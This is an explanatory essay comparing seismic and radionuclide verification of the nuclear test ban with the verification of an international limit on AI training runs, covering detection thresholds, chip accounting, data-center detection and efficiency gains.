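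That week showed that the limit was usually low, but it did not show that a small test would have stood out. In *Threshold monitoring of Novaya Zemlya* (1991), Kvaerna and Ringdal divided the recordings of the October test by 1,000, which reduced the magnitude to 2.6. They added a copy to each hour of real data from April 14, 1991, and all 24 copies stood out on the trace. They judged that in the noisier daytime hours, ordinary processing would probably have caught only one or two of the wave arrivals, too few to locate the event. A real small explosion would produce a different mix of frequencies from these scaled-down signals, and its strength would vary more from station to station. Kvaerna and Ringdal called the experiment an illustration and asked for more data.

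A longer trial covered February 1992. Kvaerna (1992), in *Continuous seismic threshold monitoring of the northern Novaya Zemlya test site*, found that the limit exceeded magnitude 2.6 for only about 50 minutes in 696 hours. Using ARCESS alone would have produced 293 peaks above that level, but combining the three arrays reduced the number to 56. Kvaerna traced each of the 56 to a known earthquake, a known regional event (mostly mine blasts) or a short gap in the ARCESS recordings.

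Kvaerna concluded from this that, in practice, no event of magnitude 2.6 or more had happened at the test site that month. An event of that size could have gone unnoticed only during those 50 minutes. Even when an earthquake is known to have caused a peak, an explosion could still be hidden behind it, so his conclusion also depends on how unlikely such a coincidence would be. He thought it unrealistic that anyone could arrange one on purpose. For the rest of the month, the evidence is stronger than the 90% figure suggests, because whenever the limit was well below 2.6, an event of magnitude 2.6 would have had a much better than 90% chance of showing up.

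In the last trial, NORSAR monitored Novaya Zemlya for the first six months of a nuclear testing moratorium that the United States, Britain, Russia and France were all observing from October 1992. In *Monitoring a moratorium* (1993), Kvaerna and Ringdal gave detailed results for the four months from December 1 to March 31. The trace had 107 peaks above magnitude 2.75, of which 40 were above 3.0. They wrote that they had matched each of those 40 to an event elsewhere, and concluded at the 90% confidence level that no event larger than 3.0 had taken place at the site.

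Their table for December 31 contains a small exception, a peak of 3.02 that it attributes to missing data from ARCESS and NORESS and local noise at FINESA, not to any event. The trace was above 2.75 for only 31 seconds, so this hardly weakens the conclusion. Still, the monitors had little usable data during that time, and the method made the gap visible.

At 09:29 GMT on the same day, the trace peaked at 2.64, and analysts found that a real event of magnitude 2.5 at Novaya Zemlya had caused the peak. Their best estimate put it slightly north of the test site, but they could not entirely rule out the site itself. The event was below the level that Kvaerna and Ringdal had set out to monitor. According to *The 31 December 1992 seismic event on Novaya Zemlya* (1994), it drew wide attention from researchers, who used it to test ways of telling explosions from earthquakes. Threshold monitoring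 had flagged the event and bounded its size but could not establish its cause. Fyen and Ringdal (1993), in *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October 1993*, observed more generally that seismologists had made more progress in detecting events than in identifying them.

### North Korea and the matching of waveforms

Seismologists used the recording of North Korea's first nuclear test, a magnitude 4.1 event on October 9, 2006, to calibrate the method for a new site. Kvaerna and Ringdal (2007), in *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site*, calculated that the primary IMS stations could typically rule out a missed event there larger than magnitude 2.3 to 2.5. Ordinary detection at three stations had a threshold of about magnitude 3.5 at the time, so it needed signals roughly ten times as strong. The low limit depended heavily on one array in South Korea. Adding a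 Chinese station outside the IMS would have lowered the limit by another 0.2 units.

Repeated tests at one site also make waveform matching, or waveform cross-correlation, possible. Two explosions in nearly the same place send waves through the same rock to the same station, so their recordings have similar shapes even if one is hundreds of times weaker. A computer slides the recording of a past explosion along the new data and calculates at each moment how closely the shapes agree. For an array, it averages the result over all the seismometers. A real match tends to appear on all of them at once, while chance resemblances tend to average out, so the technique can find signals that are barely visible to an analyst.

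Bobrov, Kitov and Rozhkov (2016), in *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation*, found such a signal two days after North Korea's test of September 9, 2016. Arrays in Russia and South Korea, both more than 400 km away, recorded a magnitude 2.1 event that routine automatic processing missed. Its waves were about 550 times weaker than the test's. Using two more stations outside the IMS, Bobrov and colleagues placed the event about 2 km from the explosion, while the standard method put it 25 km away. They concluded it was probably an aftershock.

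An explosion of magnitude 2.1 at that site would have had an estimated yield of at most 10 to 20 tonnes, so the nearest stations could detect almost any test there above that size. But the match worsens quickly with distance from the earlier explosion, and false alarms become more frequent. The technique therefore lowers the detection threshold at sites where a country has tested before, but helps much less at sites nobody has used.

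### What could a country gain from a smaller test?

A threshold of 500 tonnes, or of 90, matters less if smaller tests have little military use. The National Research Council found in 2012 that their usefulness depends on how much testing experience a country has. A country with long experience could use small tests to check parts of its computer models and modernize its arsenal. A country with less experience could learn some weapons physics, or develop an inefficient fission bomb that might threaten its region.

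More advanced weapons would require larger test explosions. The council judged that Russia and China probably could not deploy strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had already tested without several more tests of over a kiloton each. A country new to nuclear weapons would need tests of that size to have confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon. The council expected a completed IMS and well-funded American monitoring to detect such tests even if the country tried to conceal them. It also noted that the risk of detection grows with each test, so a state with a 90% chance of hiding one test would have only a 73% chance of hiding three.

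The council considered tests with yields below one tonne essentially impossible to detect from a distance. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 such experiments, and the council thought that Russia might still get some benefit from them in maintaining its weapons. But it could not identify any significant advantage to testing at that level. A simple fission bomb may need no test at all, so even a perfect monitoring network could not prevent a country from building one.

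These findings give good reason to think that the most dangerous advances require explosions large enough to detect. They are less complete for other countries, because the council was assessing threats to American security. It concluded that the United States could respond to secret small tests without testing again itself, which might be less reassuring to a country whose neighbor was working on a crude fission bomb.

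### Publishing what the network cannot see

The CTBTO has become more open about its limits. In October 2025, it declared that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet", without mentioning size (CTBTO, 2025). By February 2026, it was giving a threshold of 500 tonnes. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, the head of the organization said that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of everything it records. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, he said in April that his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

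The later statements are more accurate and more useful. If governments believed that the network detects every test, a state accused of a 50-tonne explosion could cite the lack of a detection as proof of innocence. Governments that know the limit can see that a lack of detections is only weak evidence against an explosion of that size, and that they need other evidence. Floyd noted that the treaty, once in force, provides for confidence-building measures, consultations between states, and on-site inspections for this purpose.

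Publishing a detection limit would give very little help to a cheat looking for a test small enough to hide, because governments can already see much more than a single figure. *Web Based Version of Threshold Monitoring for Near Real Time Estimation* (Kvaerna, Bolin and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that maps the network's threshold for any region and period. Its main users are the CTBTO and the national data centers of member states, including any state that might want to cheat. The United States has better monitoring equipment of its own, but the National Research Council pointed out that secrecy restricts how far American diplomats can use the results. A monitoring system that has to convince rival governments should therefore publish, along with its detections, how large an event it could have missed, where and when.

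## How small a training run could monitors rule out?

The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but the CTBTO promises to detect only those above about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent. A training halt would also have a legal limit chosen by negotiators and a detection threshold that depends on what monitors can find. The strictest of the detailed proposals would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but public evidence suggests that satellites reliably find only data centers large enough to do about 100 times that much computing in four months.

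### Where the proposals set the limit

The strictest proposal, MIRI's draft treaty, also requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much computing it takes to create a dangerous model. They chose low limits because they think setting them too high could be disastrous.

Monitors cannot read off a FLOP total from outside a building, so the draft adds a rule about hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would reach the two limits in:

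10<sup>24</sup> / (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years

10<sup>22</sup> / (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about a week

Chips rarely work at full speed during training. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of full speed when they estimate costs, which would double both times. The largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored would then need two to four years to break the ban. But it could reach the lower limit in a week or two, so the cluster rule does little to enforce the approval requirement for runs just above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The arithmetic also doesn't cover a developer who links many small clusters.

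Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. One sets the ban at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and two others, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set it at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times MIRI's figure. *A Narrow Path* also caps the speed of a computing system at 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, the full speed of about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* caps it at 10<sup>20</sup>, the full speed of about 100,000.

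### What outsiders can see

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building, electricity and cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and gives off about the same amount of heat.

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data center to recognize from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, nothing outside the building is distinctive.

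A data-center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 recognized every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. The results also cover only data centers that nobody had tried to disguise.

Electricity records are harder to interpret. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Power records can shorten the list of places to examine, but they cannot show that a particular site holds AI chips. Monitors would also need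 help from electricity companies, whereas a state can use its own satellites without permission. Neither satellites nor power records can show whether chips are being used for training or inference.

Public searches have found only a minority of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, used permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centers holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems, an estimated 10–20% of those in existence at the time. Governments with intelligence agencies and the power to demand declarations should be able to find many more, but nobody outside those governments can say how many.

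### Counting chips instead of finding buildings

Seismologists use threshold monitoring to calculate how large an explosion they could have missed, and chip accounting is the nearest equivalent for AI. Monitors estimate how many chips exist, subtract those they have located, and calculate how much training the rest could do:

largest hidden run = *N* × *s* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of chips unaccounted for, *s* is the speed of each chip and *T* is the length of the run. The formula describes the worst case, in which one developer controls all the missing chips and uses them at full speed for a single run.

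The result is less certain than a seismic limit because analysts have to infer the number of missing chips from production and sales records, whereas a seismometer measures noise directly. The size of run that could be hidden also grows with its duration, so any stated limit has to specify that duration.

Counting chips is realistic because so few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because AI development requires it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today and expect it to stay that way for some years.

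Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these too, and so estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

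If those million chips were each as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10<sup>28</sup> in four months. Public chip accounting therefore cannot rule out a hidden four-month run smaller than about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which is 10,000 times MIRI's limit. The danger is probably much smaller, since the missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners. But to rule out four-month runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by counting alone, monitors would have to account for all but 100 of the world's chips.

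Smuggling makes the count less reliable. According to a June 2025 summary by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimates that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Investigators have documented far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at the price MIRI quotes. Most of the estimated smuggling is therefore inferred from a statistical model, which a government could easily challenge in a dispute.

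### How many chips could two governments locate?

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what the United States and China could do together. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the plan. Most of the chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers that both could inspect, and send auditors to chip factories to track new ones.

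If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips remained missing, those roughly 300,000 chips could perform 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in four months. That bound is much tighter than the one public records provide, but it is still 3,000 times MIRI's limit.

The estimate is also uncertain. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's more detailed analysis, which assumes that China begins secretly diverting computing power a year before the deal. Even with competent American enforcement, the analysis gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The project acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" and says that many team members had different intuitions. The range may not be directly comparable with the 98.5%, because it measures the computing power that one country could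 divert, while the 98.5% is the share of chips that both countries could locate.

The same commenter gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is five times the 300,000 chips missing from today's stock, because the scenario assumes the world will have far more chips by the time of the deal. For 1.5 million to be no more than 1.4% of the total, the total must be over 100 million H100-equivalents. The number of unmonitored chips can therefore grow even if their percentage stays constant. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share.

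Plan A can tolerate more missing chips than a strict halt because the monitored AI systems keep improving under Plan A, and a secret project has to catch up with them. Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under MIRI's halt, no lawful competitor would be training larger models, so a secret project with the same number of missing chips could take the lead sooner.

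### The size at which enforcement fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, getting all new chips into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for the "breaking point", the facility size below which enforcement stops working.

They expect the first two tasks to stay manageable even if the limit falls. Inspectors can check each chip they know about, and in the worst case governments can cut the power to a monitored facility or stop chip production. The third task fails first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to search. They expect it to fail at around 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals a facility. With concealment, they think monitors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,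 though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

In a shorter post, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips a run needs depends on how long its developer is willing to wait. A facility's size can be converted into FLOP only by assuming a duration:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Total in about four months |
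|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

All these figures assume full speed. They suggest that searching for buildings is a reasonable way to enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP against a developer who does not hide and wants to finish within four months, but a poor way to enforce a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To enforce MIRI's limit, monitors would depend mainly on tracking chips and on human sources such as whistleblowers.

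The estimate of 10,000 may be too pessimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it rests on one piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not rule it out at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so the agreement could fail for reasons unrelated to data center size.

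The gap between the limit and the detection threshold matters more for AI than for nuclear testing. The National Research Council found that the most dangerous advances in nuclear weapons require explosions large enough to detect. There is no similar reassurance for AI. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could have done all the computing for DeepSeek-R1 in under five days, and 1,000 could have done it in about a month and a half.

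### The same FLOP buy more each year

A seismic network that could detect a one-kiloton test in 1996 can still detect one, but developers keep getting more capability from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how fast this is happening. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency triples each year, and Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was growing about fourfold a year.

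If efficiency triples every year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP now, the threshold for MIRI's ban, would then take 10<sup>22</sup>, and its developer would no longer need approval. The number of chips needed to train it in a given time would fall by the same factor.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another such advance would come with little warning.

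In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested where the gains come from by training small models with combinations of the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, a little less than a doubling each year.

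That is slower than the other estimates, possibly because the experiments were so small; MIRI's limit is 100,000 times higher. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. If so, limiting the size of runs would also hold back some efficiency gains. But Patel and Han's results suggest that a research ban would have to cover the selection and filtering of training data, because a ban on better algorithms alone could miss the larger source of progress.

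### Gains that a training limit can miss

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and in later stages, called post-training, developers teach it to be useful. One method of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful behavior more likely. Since 2024, developers have used this method heavily to create reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

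Much of the recent progress has come from these later stages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

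Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of four measures. It is hard to tell what caused the acceleration on the other three, because in the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, had their models start writing out their reasoning, and used more computing for each answer.

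A treaty can count the FLOP used in reinforcement learning, and MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training. But the draft permits inference, the computing used to produce answers. Any capability a model gains because users let it work longer would therefore require no new training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models are an early sign that large training runs may become less important, and warn that their agreement might not work if governments delay it.

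Progress in pretraining has since sped up as well. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On OpenAI's scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

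A FLOP limit would have prevented only the part of this improvement that came from larger training runs, not the part that came from better methods. The trend in loss does not show how large each part was. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that both contributed. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used much more computing power. If that is right, the jump is partly a one-time catch-up and a poor guide to future years. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. He doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

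Some people at the AI companies would rather limit a model's measured performance than its FLOP. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as an agreement not to go below a given loss until companies are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the data but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

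A limit on loss would track capability more closely than a limit on FLOP does, because loss also reflects improvements in data and algorithms. However, monitors would need access to a model to measure its loss, so loss could not help them find a hidden run or calculate how large one might be.

### Lowering the limit as methods improve

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, allows governments to change the FLOP limits after the agreement takes effect. Only a small number of governments must consent to a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If efficiency tripled every year, the limits would have to fall by two-thirds every year to forbid the same capabilities.

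Governments can vote to lower a legal limit, but that does not help monitors find smaller data centers. The CTBTO's official threshold of 500 tonnes is half of what the network's designers aimed for in the 1990s, whereas AI monitors would have to cut their threshold by two-thirds each year just to keep up. Complete tracking of new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitors would then need to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began. But those chips could still produce better models every year.

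Scher and colleagues expect that without the research ban in MIRI's draft, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models, and monitoring data centers would no longer work. In Plan A, the two governments would also restrict research, but would let AI improve mainly through more chips. The reason, according to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that better algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to a secret project. Alexander expects that algorithms and chips will improve anyway, until the computers in a university laboratory are enough to train a dangerous model. No agreement between distrustful states could be verified after that, so he thinks they should aim to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

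## How do monitors tell a nuclear test from an earthquake or a mine blast?

The lower a network's detection threshold, the more harmless events its monitors have to sort through. In *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham count 34,000 to 39,000 events in the CTBTO's main bulletin in almost every year since 2009. North Korea, the only country to announce nuclear tests this century, has announced six. If analysts mistook 1% of 36,000 harmless events a year for possible tests, they would raise 360 false alarms annually.

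### From a tremor to a published event

Eight of the CTBTO's seismic stations recorded a magnitude 4.4 tremor near the coast of central Chile. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) traces how the CTBTO's data center handled the event, which shows how the center works and how it can go wrong.

Processing begins with each station's recording. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard detector, which compares the average ground motion in a short time window with the average in a longer one. When the ratio passes a preset level, the computer records a detection and assigns it a likely wave type. A second program then searches for a place and time of origin that could explain when the waves reached several stations. If it finds one, it groups those detections into an event.

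*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, describes the three lists that the program produces. The first comes out after one hour and uses the primary seismic stations and the underwater-sound stations. The second, after four hours, adds the auxiliary seismic stations and the infrasound stations, and the third, after six hours, adds late data. The Chilean tremor was on the first list but not on the other two. Wang and colleagues found that the computer had identified the type of wave correctly at most at one of the eight stations.

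Analysts start from the six-hour list. They correct arrival times, remove events that the computer assembled from unrelated signals, and search the recordings for events it missed, which is how they restored the Chilean tremor. They save any event recorded by at least three seismic stations, or by at least two stations in either sound network. Events with stronger support, including recordings from at least three primary stations, go into the published Reviewed Event Bulletin. The center now aims to publish the bulletin within ten days, and will have to do so within two days once the treaty is in force.

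Between June 1999 and May 2023, the computer listed 1.27 million events, analysts saved 945,000 and the center published 760,000. From 2010 to 2022, 27% of the events that analysts saved were not on the computer's list. Analysts added about 36 of these a day, most of them small. Wang and colleagues matched the lists by a different method and got 36%. Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* gives 17–21%, but counts only events that analysts added through scanning. If analysts added 27–36% of the saved events over the whole period, they kept 600,000 to 690,000 of the computer's events, about half, and discarded or merged the rest.

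People do much of the analysis, and their number has grown far more slowly than the number of events. Qorbani and colleagues report that the analysis unit lacks the capacity for at least 20% of its workload, so it often brings in outside helpers.

Since January 2018, analysts have used a program called NET-VISA to find events that the older program missed. NET-VISA applies Bayes' rule to the whole set of detections. It estimates from past bulletins how often each station detects events of a given size and distance, and how often the station records false signals. It then searches for the set of events that best explains what the stations recorded.

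Ali, Qorbani and colleagues measured the gain in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* by comparing two 1,200-day periods before the change with one after it. Analysts saved 4.6% more events with the new program, about seven more a day. The older program's list got slightly shorter over the same years, probably because there were fewer earthquakes, so more earthquakes don't explain the increase. A program that learns from past earthquakes might discount an event in a place that rarely has them, which is where a secret test might happen. In a trial on 2013 data, though, the new program easily found that year's North Korean test because the stations' evidence far outweighed the unlikely location.

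### Screening out earthquakes

After analysts finish the bulletin, a computer applies a set of tests to remove events that are clearly natural or non-nuclear. Villagrán and colleagues give the typical results:

| Result | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% |
| Not considered because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Not enough data for any test | 19% |
| Tested but not screened out | 14% |

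The last group contains about 5,000 events a year. An event belongs there whenever no screening test clearly points to a harmless cause, so being in the group does not make it a suspected nuclear test.

Depth is the simplest test. The deepest hole anyone has drilled reaches about 12 km, so an event well below that must be natural. But seismologists work out depth from the arrival times of seismic waves at many stations, so it is harder to determine for small events, which few stations record.

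The center's most effective test, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), compares the magnitude of an event's body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with that of its surface waves, which travel along the surface. An explosion is compact and brief. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, usually over a larger area and a longer time, which produces stronger surface waves. An explosion therefore has a smaller surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. But the surface waves from a small event may be too weak to measure above the noise.

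The third test compares two kinds of body wave. Compressional waves, or P waves, push and pull rock in the direction they travel, and shear waves, or S waves, move it sideways. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it produces strong P waves and relatively weak S waves, while an earthquake does the opposite. For small events, the difference is clearest at high frequencies, which fade quickly with distance. Richards and Kim (1997) point out that a distant station may record a small event clearly but not receive frequencies high enough for the comparison.

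The center computes this P/S ratio but does not use it for screening. One positive result is enough to remove an event, so an unreliable test could remove a real explosion. The member states' technical working group decided that using the ratio made this mistake more likely.

The tests work less well on smaller events. They screen out about 95% of the largest earthquakes, and only 2% lack data. Between magnitudes 3.5 and 4, they screen out about 45% of events, and 38% lack data. They do not cover events below magnitude 3.5, which leaves out explosions of less than about 110 to 280 tonnes in hard rock, depending on the region.

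Mine blasts are harder to exclude because they are also explosions. Analysts can still use circumstantial evidence, since mines are at known places and tend to work regular hours. Kitov searched three days of recordings from a region of western China, where the United States alleges a secret test took place in 2020, and found 30 small events. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, and most were at spots with a history of activity, so he attributes the majority to open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had reviewed these automatic results. The pattern is also weak evidence about any single blast, because a government could set off a test near a mine during working hours.

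### Xenon and the medical-isotope problem

Monitors need radioactive material from an explosion to confirm that it was nuclear. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms creates radioactive products that chemical explosives cannot. After an underground test, the rock traps most of the solid particles, but xenon, one of these products, is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can leak out through cracks. Rain does not wash it from the air. The CTBTO was the only organization to detect radioactivity from North Korea's February 2013 test.

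The stations look for four radioactive forms of xenon, which decay at different rates. Half of any xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, and half of any xenon-133 in just over five days. The proportions in a sample can therefore help identify its source. A nuclear explosion produces xenon all at once. In a power reactor, the fuel stays in the core for more than a year, so the longer-lived forms build up relative to the others.

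The clue fades as the gas travels. After four days, about 59% of the xenon-133 remains but less than a thousandth of the xenon-135.

A few factories release xenon that looks much like a bomb's. They make a radioactive tracer for medical scans from uranium that has typically spent five to seven days in a reactor. Dissolving the uranium releases xenon that is still fresh. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution*, call these plants the main source of the world's xenon background. Research reactors add to it, and many of the samples linked to one in Canada fell in the range typical of a nuclear explosion. Hoffman and Berg conclude that screening by isotope proportions alone would produce many false alarms.

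The number of xenon detections varies greatly by station. CTBTO (2013) reported up to 400 a year at one station and only one at others. A detection that would mean little in Europe could be striking on a remote Pacific island.

Cleaner medical-isotope plants would help, and in 2013 a large Belgian producer signed a voluntary pledge to work with the CTBTO on reducing the effects of its emissions. But when Canada's plant stopped making medical isotopes in 2016, the typical xenon level across the stations that Hoffman and Berg studied hardly changed, partly because other producers made more. Hoffman and Berg suggest that analysts also use data from the plants, such as measurements of chimney emissions, to check whether a known release explains a detection. Analysts would depend on the operators to supply that data.

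### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On August 16, 1997, a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site. A prototype of the international data center, then in Arlington, Virginia, located it automatically in about an hour. A few days later, its experts published a similar location, under the Kara Sea roughly 100 km from the test site.

The CIA got the event's location wrong. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reported that on August 18 the agency sent senior officials a classified alert that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon on the island. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a complaint. On August 27 the US government said in a statement that the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister called it "an ordinary earthquake", according to Arms Control Today.

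In *Nature* that October, Richards and Kim set out the evidence that the tremor was an earthquake. The sea there is about 400 meters deep, and a secret test under it would have required a huge drilling operation. ARCESS, the nearest array in the treaty network, was out of service, so seismologists used data from KEV, a research station in northern Finland. P waves travel faster than S waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At KEV the gap was about eight seconds longer than for a 1990 nuclear explosion at the test site, which put the tremor about 80 km farther from KEV than the explosion. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* also placed the tremor at least 80 km east of the test site. The P/S ratio at KEV also matched an earthquake's.

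An aftershock followed about four hours later. Richards and Kim argued that any aftershock from a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be undetectable. The aftershock is weaker evidence against a nuclear test than the location is, because seismologists later found a probable aftershock of North Korea's much larger test in September 2016.

The CIA was suspicious partly because of the tremor and partly because Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at Novaya Zemlya that same month. Those experiments raised the prior probability of a test. But once the tremor turned out to be far out at sea, they were no longer a reason to think that an explosion had caused it.

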